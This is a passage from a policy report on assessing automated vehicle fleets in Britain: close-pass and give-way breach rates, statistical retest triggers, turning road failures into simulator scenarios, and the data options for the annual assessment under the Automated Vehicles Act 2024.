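Breaches per mile are useful for comparing the total burden on other people, but they can mislead about the quality of driving. Suppose a fleet drives 200,000 miles in a month, passes 8,000 cyclists and leaves 24 of them too little room. (These figures, and those in the examples below, are invented.) The next month, it drives the same distance but spends more time on motorways, so it passes only 4,000 cyclists and leaves 20 of them too little room.

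| Month | Close passes per 100,000 miles | Close passes per 1,000 cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 3 |
| Second | 10 | 5 |

The rate of close passes per mile has fallen, but each cyclist is now more likely to have a close pass. The assessor should report both rates and use the rate per cyclist to decide whether the driving has got worse.

These results depend on what the vehicle detects. If it fails to detect a person waiting at a crossing, it will log neither a breach nor an opportunity to give way. An assessor can estimate how many breaches are missing by putting cameras at a sample of crossings. If the cameras record 20 breaches and the vehicles logged only 15 of them, the logs include about three-quarters of breaches, and the reported rate should be raised by a third. The same cameras would show how often human drivers fail to give way at those crossings, which would be a fairer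 comparison than a national average.

### When to retest

Take the earlier limit of one ignored pedestrian in 1,000 approaches to a zebra crossing with someone waiting. If the fleet makes 5,000 such approaches in a month, a vehicle type exactly at the limit would ignore five people on average. The assessor could order a retest whenever the monthly count reaches ten:

| True rate | Average monthly count | Chance of a retest in any month |
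|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 2.5 | 0.03% |
| At the limit | 5 | 3% |
| Twice the limit | 10 | 54% |

This trigger rarely flags a good fleet, and it has a 90% chance of flagging a fleet at twice the limit within three months. A fleet exactly at the limit has about a one in three chance of a false alarm over a year, which seems tolerable if the first step is only to review the recordings and rerun the simulations. A smaller fleet would need to combine several months of counts for them to be informative.

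A second trigger should compare the rate on the road with the rate in the test. The vehicle in the earlier example ignored four people in 10,000 simulated approaches. If it ignores eight in 5,000 real ones, it is still below the threshold of ten, but its rate on the road is four times the simulated rate. If the true rates were the same, the road rate would come out this much higher only about 2% of the time. The assessor should then look for the cause in the simulator or the choice of scenarios as well as in the vehicle, because other results from the same test may be too favourable.

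A single case of blocking an ambulance or driving past a child at a crossing should be investigated without waiting for a statistical trigger, and so should any sudden change after a software update. Investigators can use the same checks that Harper and colleagues applied to a video of a real overtake.

### Turning a road failure into a scenario

After a failure on a public road, the assessor should first recreate it in the simulator as a concrete scenario, using the recorded positions and speeds, and run the software version that failed. If the simulated vehicle drives well, the simulator is missing something that mattered, and a pass by the updated software would be little evidence that the problem is fixed.

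Once the failure appears in simulation, the assessor can turn it into a logical scenario by varying the details. For a school bus, these would include the angle of approach, the width of the road, whether the stop sign is partly hidden and whether another car has just gone past. A fix that works only for the original recording will fail in some of these variations. The cases in Austin after the software update show why it is worth testing these variations, although it is unclear whether a narrow fix or a different fault caused them.

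The scenario then goes into the test set for every later version. If the failure was a breach of advice, the scenario also needs an assertion for that advice. Once the new software is in use, the assessor should check the same behaviour on the road.

### The annual assessment in Britain

Section 38 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles, including how far it is consistent with the safety principles, and to publish conclusions every twelve months. The first twelve-month period starts in the month the first authorisation takes effect. If that happens in the second half of 2027, when the government expects the framework to be ready, the first report will not appear before the second half of 2028.

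The government has not yet decided what data to use. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, describes several possible sources:

- reports from the companies responsible for the vehicles, which the department expects to include traffic infractions
- the reports that the new UN regulation requires from manufacturers, some after particular events and some at regular intervals
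- information from police forces and from highway and traffic authorities
- cameras, vehicle owners and complaints from the public.

None of these guarantees good data on advice. The police and councils need only pass on what they learn in their ordinary work, and few of them measure passing distances. Companies would report infractions, but the department was still asking how a company might tell that its vehicle had committed one. Clinch and Chamberlayne point out that the draft safety principles do not expressly address data collection or monitoring. The department has commissioned a monitoring framework, TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, but it covers only light electric pods and shuttles travelling at up to 20 mph.

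Ministers could use the Act to fill the gap, because it lets them make data collection and sharing a requirement of authorisation. They could require every company to log breaches of the same few advisory rules, using the same definitions, and to record how many opportunities there were for each breach. A close pass would still not be an infraction, but a company that failed to report its close passes would breach its authorisation requirements, and the regulator could fine it or suspend the authorisation.

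The published report should also give separate results for each company and type of road, since a fleet average can hide a bad operator. Suppose one company makes 90% of all approaches to occupied zebra crossings and ignores 0.5 people in 1,000, while another makes the remaining 10% and ignores five in 1,000. The national rate would be 0.95 in 1,000, just under a limit of one in 1,000, even though the second company ignored pedestrians at five times the permitted rate.
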